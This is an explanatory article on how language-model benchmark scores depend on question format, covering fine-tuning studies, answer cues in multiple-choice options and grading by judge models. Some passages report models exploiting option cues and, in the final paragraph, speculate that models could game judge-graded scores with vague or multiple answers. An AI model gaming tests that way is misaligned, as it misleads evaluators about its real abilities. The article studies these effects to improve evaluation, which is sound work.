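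The change was especially large for NQ-Open, a test of open-ended questions. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, rose from 0.23 to 0.74. DeepSeek had found that one model's multiple-choice scores could rise without its open-ended answers improving. In this study, much of the disagreement between the two kinds of test disappeared once every model had been fine-tuned for each test. The choice of benchmarks may have contributed to this result, since the team had excluded six on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance because it failed to improve more than a fifth of the models.

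Scores after equal practice measure what a model could do with preparation. Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for judging a model as users will receive it. The result also depends on the practice material. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on 500 maths problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a method that needs only one question with its answer. The model then practises on the test questions without their answers, and training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common response.

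Computing time is another obstacle. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 400 hours for testing them. Many benchmarks no longer come with training questions, and some commercial providers do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models.

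## Controlled repetitions and changed practice in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, June Liu and five colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, released *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, which describes the closest repetition of DeepSeek's experiment. They tested open-ended answers with the exam questions themselves instead of trivia.

### One question in four formats

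Liu and colleagues took questions from six exams, including MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU, the three on which DeepSeek's scores had risen. They kept only questions that make sense without options and have a single answer that a grader can check, which excluded questions like "Which of the following is false?". Of 80,694 questions, 11,842 passed the screening and later quality checks. Language models rewrote each of these as multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended, with three wordings per format. As a true/false item, the mercury question could become "Mercury is liquid at room temperature. Is this correct?" Human annotators checked a sample and judged that about 98% of the rewrites kept the question's meaning and 92% kept its answer.

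The team set aside 2,366 questions for testing before the rewriting began, so no version of a test question could enter the training data. A model counted as solving a question in a given format if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. The strictest measure was the share of questions that a model solved in all four formats.

The main experiment used GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The team fine-tuned one copy on only the multiple-choice versions of the training questions. It fine-tuned two other copies on 30% of the questions in all four formats and the rest as multiple choice. For one of these copies, the team chose the 30% at random, and for the other it chose the questions on which the original model was least consistent across formats. The team repeated multiple-choice examples so that all three copies trained on the same number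 of examples, about 54,000. A fourth copy trained on every question in every format, or about 114,000 examples.

The table gives the percentage of test questions that each copy solved.

| Fine-tuning | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open-ended | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
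| 30% in all formats, random | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 |
| 30% in all formats, least consistent | 51.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 17.8 |
| Everything in all formats | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 19.6 |

Multiple-choice training raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points, did not change the open-ended score, and lowered the fill-in score by 2.2 points. With 2,366 test questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance may explain some of the 2.2-point drop. Chance is unlikely to explain the 5.5-point gain or the 4-point rise in the open-ended score after mixed training.

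Meta's Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. It solved 6.7% of the questions in all four formats before training, 6.8% after multiple-choice training and 13.0% after training with a random 30% in all formats. The team also tested its GLM4-9B copies on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Multiple-choice training raised the score on its multiple-choice tasks from 54.3% to 56.0%, while the open-ended score fell from 23.4% to 22.3%. This is weaker evidence than the matched questions because the changes are small and the tasks differ between formats.

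### What the repetition settles

DeepSeek's trivia tests could have missed new knowledge of the exam subjects. In this experiment, the open-ended and multiple-choice questions cover the same facts, so better knowledge of the subjects should have raised both scores. Training on mixed formats helped while training on multiple choice alone did not, and the amount of training can't explain the difference because both used the same number of examples.

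Separating the training and test questions has a drawback, however. GLM4-9B may well have learned the facts stated in its 9,476 training questions, but most of the test questions were about other facts. DeepSeek's model saw about 2,000 times as many questions, which could have covered far more of the facts tested in C-Eval and CMMLU. Liu and colleagues did not train a model on the lettered version of a question and then ask it the open-ended version of the same question, which would show whether it learns facts from multiple-choice practice.

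Some overlap between training and test questions probably remained, because MMLU-Pro, one of the six exams, reuses questions from MMLU. This overlap should have raised the open-ended score after multiple-choice training, so the flat score is stronger evidence that such training doesn't improve open-ended answers. The overlap could also have slightly inflated the gains from mixed training.

Open-ended scores rose after mixed training, which included several thousand open-ended examples. Few of those examples could have supplied facts needed for the test. The model more likely learned how to answer such questions, for instance by committing to one short answer. If so, open-ended scores also depend on skill with the format, and an unchanged score doesn't necessarily mean unchanged knowledge.

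The comparison with multiple choice alone covers two models, both close in size to DeepSeek's 7B model. Larger models may depend less on the format. Without any of this training, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the questions in all four formats, a higher share than GLM4-9B reached after the fullest version of that training.

### Multiple-choice questions as a repair

Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* that a model has a real weakness if it has learned an answer but cannot pick the matching letter, and that multiple-choice training might be a sensible way to fix this. Their 1.5B model supports 12 languages, with a focus on Russian. They had pre-trained it on about 2.6 trillion tokens, a small amount for a recent model.

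Podolskiy and colleagues based their argument on an observation by Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues in *SmolLM2* (2025), who scored their 1.7B model on MMLU throughout pre-training. The lettered score rose above chance only after 6 trillion tokens, while the cloze score appeared to level off. Gu and colleagues had seen a similar delay in a larger model. Podolskiy and colleagues concluded that small models struggle mainly with the format. Gamayun would finish pre-training long before 6 trillion tokens, so they decided to teach it the format afterwards.

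The Gamayun team had Google's Gemma 3 12B write four multiple-choice questions about each of a set of educational web pages. This produced about 380,000 questions, roughly 16% of Gamayun's fine-tuning data. Some questions labelled the options with letters and others with numbers, and the expected answer was sometimes the label alone and sometimes the label with the full text. The team took all the pages from Gamayun's pre-training data because earlier research suggested that new facts introduced during fine-tuning can make a model more likely to invent things. If Gamayun had already learned what was on those pages, the questions should have mostly taught it how to handle the multiple-choice format.

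The report contains no comparison with a Gamayun model fine-tuned without these questions. Its appendix gives MMLU scores at three stages:

| Stage | MMLU, lettered options |
|---|---|
| Before instruction data entered pre-training | 29.0 |
| Finished base model | 43.9 |
| After fine-tuning | 46.4 |

Most of the improvement came before the fine-tuning that used the 380,000 questions. Fine-tuning added 2.5 points, and the multiple-choice questions were only part of the fine-tuning data. The earlier 14.9-point rise is also hard to interpret, because the last stage of pre-training also added more maths, code and general knowledge.

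The appendix only partly supports the wider argument. Instruction tuning raised the scores of Llama 3.2 1B by 14.4 points and Gemma 3 1B by nearly 17, while Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2, both pre-trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, gained nothing. Podolskiy and colleagues infer that long pre-training already teaches the format. But Olmo 2 1B, pre-trained on only 4 trillion tokens, also gained nothing, so the choice of data probably matters as well as the amount.

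Repairing a weakness is hard to distinguish from preparing for a test here, since the report lists the 380,000 questions as a "Synthetic MMLU dataset". The report also suggests that Alibaba may have skewed Qwen's pre-training data toward tasks like MMLU, because Qwen3-1.7B leads Gamayun by 13.8 points on MMLU but by less than half a point on average across the English tests. Users may gain little from the repair, because multiple-choice requests made up only 7.2% of the tasks in one collection of conversations with ChatGPT, according to *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025).

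DeepSeek kept multiple-choice questions out of the training data for its 2023 models but later trained on them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on a model that reasons at length before it answers, lists 22,000 multiple-choice science questions among the data for reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewards those that reach the correct answer. Multiple-choice questions suit this method because a program can check a letter. There are far fewer questions than the 20 million of 2023, and the model has to reason its way to an answer instead of copying one from an example. Still, it earns the same reward whether it works out the answer or eliminates the other options. DeepSeek also tested R1 on MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU, so R1's lead over the 2023 models on these exams may come partly from practice.

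### What the options give away

Answer options can help even a model that has no trouble answering by letter. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model that scored 39% on MMLU when shown only the answer options, without the questions. They found larger effects on newer exams. The model scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would score 10%. In one MMLU-Pro chemistry question, nine options end in the unit J/K and the listed answer is just 0.

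Language models wrote many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which may have made the problem worse. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, the score reached 61% with the questions withheld. A language model also wrote Gamayun's practice questions, so they could have trained it to use cues in model-written options as well as to answer with letters.

These scores show how much information the options contain, but a model that sees the whole question need not use it. Raman and colleagues tested how much models do use, with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They let each model reason about a question without options and write its own answer, then compared this with its score when it saw the options before reasoning. Let F be the score without options, M the score with them and n the number of options. By the earlier formula, a model with perfect format skill should score F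 + (1 − F)/n, so the excess is

E = M − [F + (1 − F)/n]

Suppose a model scores 60% without answer options and 90% with four. Knowledge and guessing account for 70 of the 90 points, and the other 20 must come from the options or from some other difference between the two tests. A positive E means a model scored higher than knowledge, guessing and perfect format skill could explain.

Nearly every model scored higher with options than without. For models with more than about 50 billion parameters, the difference was 30 to 40 points before any allowance for guessing, and reasoning models generally had the largest excess. An innocent explanation, that the model made a small error, found that its answer wasn't listed and picked the nearest option, accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

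Some of the gap may come from the grading. Raman and colleagues used a program that compares numbers and formulas, which could reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. A further experiment avoids this problem by keeping the options. The team replaced one option in every question with "No other option is correct", which removed the right answer in 1/n of the questions, where n is the number of options. When reasoning models first worked without options and then saw these altered lists, they scored 2 to 15 points lower than with ordinary options. The models were apparently relying on the right answer being listed to find it.

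Larger sets of harder options did not reliably solve the problem. Most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options alone than from MMLU's, but two models from the French company Mistral gained more. Whether a model reasoned before or after seeing the options mattered more. A model's multiple-choice score remained a good guide to its open-ended answers if it had to finish reasoning before it saw the options and then name a letter immediately. That procedure is hard to apply to models that always reason before they reply.

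Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that a model that answers correctly from the options alone isn't always cheating. They gave 12 models only the options from three exams, and all 12 beat chance. They then read 180 of the models' reasoning traces on school science questions. In some, the model relied on superficial cues, such as choosing the only item in a list that doesn't belong in a kitchen. More often, it recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When a model proposed a question, it matched the real one 83% of the time if the model then chose the correct answer, and 9% of the time if it chose wrongly.

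Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some of these questions in training, and a model's written trace may not accurately show how it reached its answer. A high score without the question does not prove that a model is ignorant, because reconstructing a question from four options takes knowledge. But such a score is still a poor guide to what the model would write for a user who supplies no options.

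### Free answers and fallible judges

The direct remedy is to remove the options and have a second model compare the written answer with a reference answer. The second model does not need to solve the question itself. Chandak and colleagues proposed this method, which they call answer matching.

They tried this on 17 models with questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test. Several small commercial chat models rose in the rankings, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers both fell considerably. The researchers suggest that companies tune their commercial models for conversation, which would help those models when they write freely. Heavier multiple-choice practice among the models that fell could also explain the changes, and the rankings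 alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Scores also fell, with the best models reaching only about 60% on GPQA Diamond. This leaves room to measure progress on a test where scores had seemed close to the maximum.

An obvious objection is that the judging model makes mistakes, whereas a program can grade letters perfectly. The relevant comparison, though, is how well each method identifies the questions that a model can answer on its own. Chandak and colleagues measured this with Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

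π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is how often two graders agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often they mark answers correct. The correction matters because, if a model gets 70% of questions right, a grader that marks every answer correct would agree with a perfect grader 70% of the time. That grader's π would be about −0.18.

A program can reliably check free-form answers to difficult MATH problems, so its results serve as the standard. Agreement with that standard was as follows.

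| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

The reference answer made far more difference than the size of the judge. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the standard, the model had received multiple-choice credit for a problem it could not solve unaided. Cloze scoring supplied part of the evidence against newer models' lead on MMLU, and its very low figure here is a reason for some caution about that method. But competition problems need to be worked out, and cloze scoring gives a model no room to do so, so the figure may be much better for questions of plain fact.

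For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, people graded about 800 answers from each exam. The larger recent DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Liu and colleagues used a majority vote of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which matched human judgment on 95.3% of a sample of 200 answers. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and an error rate near 5% is larger than their reported 4-point gain in open-ended answers. However, errors that affected every version of GLM4-9B equally would not create such a gain. The judges would have to favour the style of answer that mixed training produced, which is possible but untested.

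Answer matching also works for fewer questions than multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions, because many were too vague without options or had several good answers. Law, history and psychology lost the most questions. Matching cost no more overall than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they saw options, often because they solved the problem first and then went through the list.

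The most serious weakness of scores assigned by a judge model may appear only once developers start to compete on them. A model could learn to get its answers accepted by making them vague or listing several. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that evaluators also keep reporting multiple-choice results, so that a model that does well only when another model grades it will attract suspicion.
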